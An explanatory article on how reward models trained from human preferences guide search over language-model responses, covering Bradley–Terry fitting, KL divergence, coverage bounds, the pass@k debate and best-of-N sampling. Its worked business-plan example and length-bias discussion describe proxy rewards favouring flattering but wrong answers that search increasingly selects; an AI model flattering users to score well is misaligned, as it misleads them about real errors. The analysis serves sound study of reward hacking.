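# How reward models guide search over responses in preference-trained language models

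## Language models, preference data and reward models

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer one small piece at a time. It chooses each piece partly at random, so the same question can lead to a vast number of answers, some much better than others. A developer can check an arithmetic answer with a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to write code that checks whether an explanation is clear or a letter of condolence is tactful. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the comparisons, and use its scores to find good answers. If they also train the language model itself to write answers that score highly, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

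The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which clip showed the better behaviour. One neural network learned a reward from the answers while another learned to maximise it. About an hour of human judgment was enough to teach a backflip, for which it's unclear how to write a reward by hand. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to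 general requests. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate written demonstrations, collected rankings of the model's outputs, then applied reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was trained with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection.

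### Tokens, responses and policies

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. The generated text is the response, also called a "completion" in many papers.

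These step-by-step probabilities also fix a probability for each complete response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, write the probability of a sequence as a product. For a response to a prompt it reads:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

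If a response has three tokens, including the end marker, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Real responses can be hundreds of tokens long, so any particular one is usually extremely unlikely, even when similar responses are common.

It is often convenient to ignore individual tokens and treat the language model as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Such a rule is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A robot's policy has to choose a series of actions while its surroundings change. The usual setup for language models, as Lambert explains, is much simpler because the prompt is the situation, the entire response counts as one action, the reward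 arrives once at the end, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

A search over responses needs a policy to start from. This is the base model, which papers also call the reference policy. In practice it is usually a model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating examples. (Some authors, Lambert among them, reserve "base model" for the raw network before any such training, which tends to ramble on from a question instead of answering it.)

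### Collecting comparisons

Researchers ask people to compare responses, rather than write or score them, mostly because comparing is easier. Telling a good answer from a bad one takes less skill than writing a good one, and Liu and colleagues add that for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct response. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to provide than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

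In the basic setup, an annotator sees a prompt with two responses side by side and picks the better one. Some early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie, but the developers kept only which response won, not the strength of the preference. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

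Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model's response is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's response names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was true at the model's last update and a suggestion to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response go into the training set.

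Such a record does not measure how good either response is. The chosen response may only be less wrong than the other, and Lambert notes that models can still learn from pairs in which both are incorrect. Annotators also disagree. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, even though the researchers had trained them closely and monitored their work throughout. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%. A reward model therefore has to learn a consistent scale from relative and quite noisy judgments.

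Good comparisons are also expensive. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Developers want the compared responses to come from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because each model writes differently and the reward model has to be reliable on that model's responses.

### Fitting the reward model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired contests. It assumes that every contestant has a hidden strength and that the chance of winning depends on the difference between two strengths. The Elo ratings of chess players work on the same principle. With responses as contestants and r as the score:

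P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If responses A and B have the same score, the difference is zero and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.5. If A has a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the probability is about 0.73. With a difference of 3.0, it is about 0.95.

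The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and developers can put the zero anywhere. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also sets no maximum score, since the sigmoid never reaches 1 however far apart two scores are.

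Training needs a number that is small when the predictions fit the annotators' choices. That number is the loss, and for one comparison it is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the earlier scores of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the reward model gives A a probability of 0.73 of being chosen and B a probability of 0.27. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the annotator chose B, the loss is about 1.31. Each training step adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response that was not chosen, so it is nearly three times as strong when the annotator chooses B as when the annotator chooses A.

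Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model that can already answer questions and adding a layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and response, typically at the last token, into a single number. The same network scores each response in a pair separately. Lambert reports that developers commonly train for only one pass over the comparisons, because the network starts to memorize them if training continues.

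This use of the formula differs from the original one in how many comparisons each item gets. A chess player plays many games. In a public arena where people compare chatbots, 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average, which is plenty for estimating one strength per chatbot. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a response in a preference dataset typically takes part in one comparison. That alone is not enough to estimate its strength. The method still works because the reward model computes the score from the text. Responses with similar internal representations get similar scores, so a comparison between two responses also helps to estimate the scores of others that resemble them. For the same reason, the reward model will score any text, including text quite unlike anything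 an annotator has judged.

Sun and colleagues also state the assumptions about annotators that the formula requires. Each response has one fixed value, each annotator perceives that value with some personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. (Using a normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's classical model.) The first assumption seems by far the most doubtful. If one group of people wants short answers and another wants long ones, a single value per response can't represent both preferences, and the fitted score will be a compromise that may suit neither group.

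In their view, the exact formula matters less than one might expect, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order to pick out the best one. That seems right for picking a single best response, but methods that weigh *how much* better one response is than another also depend on the size of the differences between rewards.

### True reward and proxy reward

A reward model's score for a response is called the proxy reward. The true reward is how good the response actually is, by whatever standard the proxy stands for. A search raises the proxy reward and is intended to raise the true reward as well.

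A reward model's scores can differ from what the developers wanted for at least two reasons. Annotators may favour something other than what the developers wanted, such as a confident tone over a correct claim. The reward model may also fail to reproduce the annotators' judgments, since it has limited capacity and has seen relatively few of them. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this second kind of error by asking people to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checking whether their larger reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as separate human evaluators preferred the edited version (84.1%). But when the edits made the summary shorter, the figure fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. The reward model had learned a stronger bias towards length than the annotators had.

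Experimenters can't measure the true reward directly, so they must either go back to human judges or use a substitute. A common substitute is a larger "gold" reward model. Its scores are treated as the true reward, and a smaller model is trained on its preferences to serve as the proxy. This makes it easy to measure the "true" reward on any number of responses, but it assumes that the proxy differs from the gold model in roughly the way that real reward models differ from human judgment.

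### KL divergence

A search changes which responses are likely, and it helps to have a measure of how far it has moved from the base model. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Draw a response from the new policy, work out how many times likelier it is under the new policy than under the base model, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over all the responses the new policy might produce:

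KL(new ‖ base) = sum over responses y of new(y) × log( new(y) / base(y) )

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, "yes" and "no", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. A new policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence would be zero if the new policy also gave "yes" a probability of 0.5.

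If the base model instead says "yes" with probability 0.01 and the new policy raises that to 0.5, the divergence is 1.61 nats. This is more than four times the 0.37 nats in the first example, though the probability of "yes" rose by a similar amount. The divergence is large when a rare response becomes common, and infinite when the new policy gives any probability to a response that had zero probability under the base model. It is also asymmetric, since going from 0.9 back to 0.5 in the first example gives 0.51 nats rather than 0.37. It therefore isn't a distance in the mathematical sense, though researchers often call it one.

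Developers can't sum over all the responses a real language model could give, but they can easily estimate the result by sampling responses from the new policy, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the differences. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this difference from the reward during training, partly to stop the policy from settling on a single response and partly to keep its responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

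### Where the search takes place

A chatbot usually answers a question with a single response sampled from its policy, without comparing it to alternatives. Any search over responses mostly happened during training, when the policy generated responses to many prompts, a reward model scored them, and each update made the high-scoring responses more likely. After enough updates, a single sample tends to be the kind of response that scored well.

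A developer can also search when the model is answering, either by sampling many responses and returning the one with the highest proxy reward (best-of-N sampling) or by using scores to steer a response while the model is writing it. None of these methods lists all the possible responses. The reward model only scores what a policy produces, and the search shifts probability, or the final choice, towards high scores.

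Reward models fitted to human comparisons are now one source of scores among several. Post-training (everything developers do to a model after its initial training on web text) relies heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Preference reward models score much of what such programs can't check. The last stage of the published training recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use. Developers also use reward models to filter training examples and rerank finished responses.

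Comparisons increasingly come from AI as well as from people. A developer can ask a language model which of two responses better follows a written principle, then train a reward model on its choices, or use the judging model's assessment directly as the reward. In a variant that spread in 2025, the judge is also given a rubric, which is a checklist for the particular prompt. Lambert describes AI feedback as low in noise and high in bias, and human feedback as high in noise and low in bias. He says that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In a search, these AI scores are proxies, as a fitted reward model's scores are, and a rubric can omit something that matters just as an annotator can overlook it.

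### An example with three kinds of response

Suppose a user asks a model to review a business plan with a serious mistake in its costs. For simplicity, assume that every response the base model might give is one of three kinds, and that all responses of the same kind have the same rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
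| Ordinary: sensible general comments that miss the mistake | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent: finds the mistake and explains how to fix it | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Flattering but wrong: praises the plan and calls the costs sound | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The numbers are invented, but the error is plausible. Lambert notes that preference data can overweight supportiveness or confidence relative to accuracy, and training on such data reinforces agreement with the user. The reward model in the table scores ordinary responses correctly and excellent ones well above them. Its one bad mistake is on a kind of response that the base model produces once in a hundred draws.

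Without search, the user gets one response sampled from the base model, and the mean true reward is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 0.0 = 0.54.

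## How large the space of responses is and how much of it a search can reach

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes a response 200 tokens long, about two paragraphs. Each position can hold any token, so there are 100,000^200, or 10^1000, possible sequences. Almost all of them are gibberish, and no reward model could ever score more than a vanishing fraction of them, so the search has to rely almost entirely on the base model's probabilities to narrow the space.

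The entropy of the next-token choice, which measures in nats how spread out the probabilities are, gives a rough idea of how much they narrow the space of responses. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured an average of 0.44 nats per token for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. That is equivalent to an even choice among 1.55 tokens at each step, or among about 10^38 responses over 200 tokens. This is far fewer than the roughly 10^1,000 possible responses, but still far too many to list.

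The other sequences are still possible in principle. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every token some positive probability, so every finite response has some too, unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. It is therefore more useful to ask how many samples a response would take than whether the base model can produce it.

### The chance of meeting a kind of response

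A search rarely needs one exact string. It needs some response of a certain kind, such as any review that finds the mistake in the business plan. Let p be the total probability that the base model gives to a kind of response. One sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

P(at least one in N samples) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Samples | p = 0.01 | p = one in a million |
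| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

When p is small, the chance that all N samples miss, (1 − p)^N, is close to e^(−pN). With N = 1/p samples, the chance of at least one hit is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, and with three times as many it is about 95%. This is why the usual rule is that finding a kind of response takes about 1/p samples. Conversely, if N samples contain no hit, p is probably below 3/N.

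The formula also applies to unwanted responses. In the business-plan example, the flattering but wrong review has a probability of 0.01, so a batch of 100 samples is more likely than not to include one.

### Coverage

The 1/p rule needs a definite kind of response to look for. Often there is only a better policy, one that spreads its probability over many responses and favours some of them more than the base model does. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well the base model covers such a policy with a coverage coefficient:

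coverage = average of better(y) / base(y), over responses y drawn from the better policy

If the two policies are identical, the coefficient is 1. It grows as the better policy puts more probability on responses the base model rarely produces, so a large coefficient means *poor* coverage. Suppose the better policy is the base model restricted to one kind of response, which the base model produces with probability p. Then every ratio is 1/p, and so is the coefficient. For a policy that only writes the excellent business-plan reviews, the coefficient is 1/0.09, or about 11.

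Uniform coverage is a stricter measure that uses the largest ratio instead of the average one. The two measures differ greatly for long responses. Suppose that at each of 200 steps the base model chooses evenly between two tokens, and the better policy chooses the first with probability 0.55. For a response made up entirely of first tokens, the ratio is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. The average ratio per step is 0.55 × 1.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.01, so the coverage coefficient is 1.01^200, or about 7.

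For this reason, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that the largest ratio is modest for any reasonable better policy when responses are long and can vary in quality beyond being right or wrong. They work with the tail of the ratios, including the probability that a response drawn from the better policy is at least M times likelier under that policy than under the base model. In the two-token example with M = 100, this probability is below 1%, which seems a fairer description of two policies that hardly differ than the largest ratio is.

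### A limit on every method

Coverage also limits what a search can guarantee when the reward model makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues judge a method by its regret, which is the mean true reward of a better policy minus the mean true reward of the responses the method returns. They judge the reward model by its squared error, the average of (proxy reward − true reward)² over responses from the base model. They proved that no method can guarantee a regret below:

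¼ × √(coverage × squared error)

With a coverage coefficient of 100 and a squared error of 0.0025, this is ¼ × √0.25 = 0.125. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.05 on the base model's responses can lead to a loss of an eighth of the scale.

For example, suppose one response in a hundred is of an unusual kind, and the reward model gives every response a score of 0.5. That score is right for the other 99, but the unusual kind is worth either 1 or 0, and which one can't be determined from the samples or scores. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. A method has a regret of 0.5 if it always returns the unusual kind when it is worth 0, or never returns it when it is worth 1. Choosing between the two kinds by a coin toss gives the best guarantee, a regret of 0.25 in either case. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all have the same score.

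The bound describes a worst case. For any method, some combination of true reward, reward model and better policy leads to at least this much regret, but regret may be lower with the reward models that developers actually train. The proof requires a coverage limit of at least 16 and assumes that the method uses only the base model's samples and probabilities and the proxy scores, so it doesn't cover methods that also use a second reward model or a program that checks answers. Best-of-N sometimes can't get close to this bound, although a more pessimistic method can.

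Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's mistakes. Sriraman and Block raise two stronger objections. Doubling all the scores changes the squared error but not the ranking of the responses, and when annotators only compare responses, it's unclear in what sense a numerical true reward exists. They instead count how often the proxy and true rewards disagree about which of two base-model responses is better. A reward model can have no disagreements and still have an arbitrarily large squared error. But a low disagreement rate doesn't guarantee low regret in true reward, so their results concern win rates.

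The coverage coefficient also appears in the theory of training. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different Huang) analyzes the policy that maximizes reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, this policy makes no response more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000.

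### How often many samples include a correct answer

In mathematics and programming, researchers can check every sample automatically, so they can measure directly how often a search could find a correct answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 821 olympiad-level problems. The model solved 10.2% of them with one sample per problem and 69.1% with 256. On MATH500, an easier set, the share solved rose from 34.5% to 96.2%. The chance of success must vary widely between the olympiad problems, because if it were 10.2% on each, 256 samples would have solved practically all of them. On many of the 31% left unsolved, the model's probability of a correct answer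 must be well below 1 in 256.

Wu and colleagues drew far more samples, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. Their 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 93.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, when it had 8,192 attempts at each. On a hard graph-colouring task, its success rate rose from 12% with one attempt to 100% with 2,048. But on a puzzle about counting legs, the rate rose from 4% to only 40% with 1,024 attempts, and on more than a third of the non-mathematical questions, neither the base model nor a further-trained version ever succeeded.

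These are small models, and a stronger model would start from higher probabilities. Pass@k is also an upper limit on what a search can return, because someone or something still has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones, and it can't be measured at all for a letter of condolence. (How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one, the generation-verification gap, matters again for training.)

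### Whether training reaches further than sampling

Each training update changes the policy that generates the next batch, so in principle the probability of a kind of response could rise in stages from one in a million to one in ten. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this happens in practice, mostly about reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers.

Yue and colleagues started the dispute. They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models were better with one sample, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 samples. In their own training runs on the olympiad problems they used GRPO, an algorithm that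 samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes the ones that beat the group's average likelier:

| Policy | Solved with 1 sample | Solved with 256 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 training steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At 150 steps, the difference in the last column is about seven problems out of 821, and three of the five other algorithms Yue and colleagues tried matched or slightly exceeded the base model. The decline with longer training is harder to dismiss. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes the base model's existing solutions easier to sample but adds no new ones. Distillation,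 training a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole curve.

The hitting probability is again part of the explanation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe what happens in GRPO when every response in a group is wrong. Every reward equals the group average of 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. With groups of eight and a success probability of 0.001 per response, this happens on about 124 of every 125 visits to the problem. With a reward model trained on preferences, training would seldom stall this way, because the model rarely gives eight responses the same score. The update would push the policy towards the highest-scoring response, even if all eight were bad.

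One reply was that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a response as a success only if its answer was correct and a separate 8-billion-parameter model also judged its reasoning correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version that other researchers had trained. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 samples. The stricter measure showed little difference on two easier sets and no improvement on one with many physics problems.

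This objection is reasonable, but it is hard to say how much of the original result it explains. Yue and colleagues had read the successful solutions to the hardest problems themselves. Of 25 such problems that the base model solved on a set of school mathematics questions, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning, as did 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. These samples are small, and the automatic judge used in the reply can also make mistakes.

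Another reply was that the training had been too short and too narrow. To overcome this, NVIDIA trained its ProRL models with reinforcement learning for much longer and on varied tasks. Wu and colleagues compared one of these models with its base model. Out of about 3,400 questions, the ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Some of these changes must be luck, since a question with a success probability near 1/N can be solved or missed by chance, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight of their comparisons between models before and after training. The gains were not all luck either, since on three puzzle tasks the ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of samples they tried.

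Experiments with controlled training data suggest that the gains from reinforcement learning depend heavily on how far its problems are from the base model's training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but never pass@128. When they trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42%. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed, was much less useful. This fits the earlier results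 fairly well, because standard mathematics and coding problems resemble much of a base model's training data.

It is less clear how far training can go beyond familiar problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training data excluded every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a longer form built on it. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely wrote them for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Through reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, the model learned to produce them.

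Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a more limited result. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or by either method at random, and then applied GRPO to longer problems. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the models that knew only the forward method and 50% for those that knew only the backward one. The models that knew both reached at least 95%, because they learned which method suited which problem. The models also got better at using the methods they knew, but no new method appeared. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy on mathematics problems requiring a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings after reinforcement learning. The Countdown result may not conflict with these findings, since A/B + C is a new arrangement of familiar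 operations, whereas working backwards is a different way to approach the problem.

If the base model has no successes to learn from, a developer can supply some. Cai and colleagues used 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve, then trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit before applying reinforcement learning with GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method includes solutions from a stronger model, the gain isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can find such answers by itself.

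## Sampling many responses and keeping the best

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to search with a reward model. For each prompt, the software follows three steps:

1. Sample N responses independently from the base model.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie.

Best-of-N, which many papers call "rejection sampling" or "reranking", needs no training, and the developer only has to choose N. The base model's weights stay the same, but users see responses from a different distribution. Best-of-N is therefore a separate policy, and its difference from the base model can be derived using basic probability theory.

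### How highly the winner ranks

A response's quantile, u, is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than it. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base model would write. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, a response sampled from the base model is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1.

The winner's quantile is below u only if all N samples fall below u. The samples are independent, so this has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

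density of u = N × u^(N−1)

With N = 16, the density is 16 at the very top of the range and about 0.0005 at the median, so best-of-16 is 16 times as likely as the base model to return a top response and about 1/2,000 as likely to return a median one.

The proxy win rate against the base model is N/(N + 1), because a fresh sample from the base model scores below the winner with probability u, and the average of u under this density is N/(N + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a quicker argument. Suppose there are N + 1 samples, one of which is set aside as the opponent. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(N + 1). If ties are possible and count as half a win, the win rate is at most N/(N + 1).

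People prefer the best of many samples much less often than the reward model's scores predict. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, then asked people to compare best-of-64 answers with single samples. According to the reward model's scores, the best-of-64 answer should win about 98% of the time, but people preferred it 68% of the time. The reward model's errors probably explain part of the gap, but annotators also disagree so often that even a perfect choice among 64 answers would probably fall well short of 98%.

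### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

For best-of-N with continuous scores, a response at quantile u is N × u^(N−1) times likelier than under the base model. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives the KL divergence:

KL = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u)

For the winner's quantile, the average of log u is −1/N, which gives the standard formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

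The formula is exact when scores are continuous and no single response has a noticeable probability. Many papers treated it as always exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound for actual language models. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with a probability of 0.5. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because best-of-N can at most return the better output every time.

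The formula's error depends on how likely the samples are to repeat. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 64 and δ equal to one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. Long, open-ended responses are usually improbable enough to keep the error small, but short factual ones may not be. When the researchers asked Gemma 9B, a small open model, for the capital of France, the formula's estimate was already well above the true divergence at about 20 samples.

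Tied scores have the same effect. In the business-plan example, the base model writes a flattering but wrong review with probability 0.01, and all such reviews have the same score. A policy that always returned one would have a divergence of log 100, or 4.61 nats. Best-of-N can't exceed that, but the formula gives 5.91 for N = 1,000. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, note that later work proved similar bounds without assuming that every response has a different score. Because the formula can overstate the divergence but never understate it, published graphs that plot best-of-N's win rate against the formula may make the method look slightly worse than it is, but never better.

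### Why each doubling buys less

The winner's expected score depends on the shape of the score distribution as well as on N. If Q(u) is the score at quantile u, then, as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives:

expected score of the winner = integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

For normally distributed scores, the integral gives the gains in the last column, in standard deviations above the base model's mean.

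| N | Proxy win rate against one base sample | KL formula (nats) | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Going from one sample to two adds 0.56 standard deviations, going from 32 to 64 adds 0.27, and going from 500 to 1,000 adds only 0.20.

The highest-scoring of N samples typically falls around the top 1/N of the base model's responses, so doubling N from 8 to 16 moves it from about the top eighth to the top sixteenth. If scores are normally distributed, the cutoffs for the top eighth, sixteenth and thirty-second are 1.15, 1.53 and 1.86 standard deviations above the mean. Each doubling adds less because scores become rarer at an increasing rate further above the mean. For large N, the expected gain grows roughly like √(2 log N), reaching only about 4.9 standard deviations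 with a million samples.

If high scores thin out more slowly, as in an exponential distribution, each doubling of the number of responses raises the best score by about the same amount. If many responses already score close to a fixed maximum, the gains shrink faster. In every case, the spread in scores among the base model's responses to the same prompt limits the gain.

### Only the order of the scores matters

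Best-of-N only compares scores, so it returns the same response from the same samples under any strictly increasing rescaling (one that always gives a higher number to a response that had a higher score). For example, a developer could double every score, add 100, or map the scores into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid. This insensitivity to rescaling suits reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, whose scores have no natural zero.

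If the reward model in the business-plan example gave the flattering reviews 0.91 or 1,000 instead of 1.0, they would still beat the excellent ones at 0.9, and best-of-N would return them exactly as often. Putting a ceiling on the scores doesn't help either, so long as their order survives. The choice changes only if the rescaling alters the order or creates ties. (A variant called soft best-of-N draws the winner at random with odds that depend on the scores, so it does use their sizes.)

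The expected proxy reward, by contrast, does depend on the scale, and in this example it is easy to calculate. Best-of-N returns an ordinary review only if all N samples are ordinary, which has probability 0.90^N. It returns a flattering one whenever the batch contains at least one, with probability 1 − 0.99^N. Otherwise it returns an excellent one. For N = 16:

0.185 × 0.5 + 0.666 × 0.9 + 0.149 × 1.0 ≈ 0.84

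The expected proxy reward is 0.54 with one sample, 0.84 with 16, 0.95 with 64 and 0.99 with 256. Much of the later rise comes from the flattering reviews, so the true reward eventually falls. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) similarly attributes the harm from extra samples to wrong answers that outscore right ones at the very top of the score range.

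### What it costs

A best-of-N answer takes about N times as much computation to generate as a single sample, and the reward model also has to process all N responses. The user doesn't necessarily wait N times as long, because a graphics processor (GPU) can generate as many responses in parallel as its memory can hold. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which one 80-gigabyte GPU could hold 120 responses at once, so best-of-3,840 needed 32 GPUs or 32 times as long on one.

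They also used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge to measure how much the extra samples improved the responses. By the same counting argument, the best of 3,840 samples should have a higher proxy score than the best of 120 about 97% of the time (3,840 out of 3,960). The judge preferred it 62.9% of the time on average across three language models, and 53.4% of the time for the one model that had already had instruction training. Doubling the samples from 1,920 to 3,840 added less than half a percentage point to the average.

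A developer could use the same computation for a larger model rather than for more samples. Nakano and colleagues compared combinations of model size and number of samples for WebGPT and found it efficient to use some sampling, "but not too much". They chose 4 samples from a 760-million-parameter model, 16 from a 13-billion-parameter model and 64 from a 175-billion-parameter model.

### Abandoning weak candidates early

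Much of the computation goes into finishing responses that are unlikely to win. In one example, Sun, Haider and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to a prompt and scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. If they had known the eventual winner's score at 256 tokens, they could have stopped every response that scored lower at that point, saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same response.

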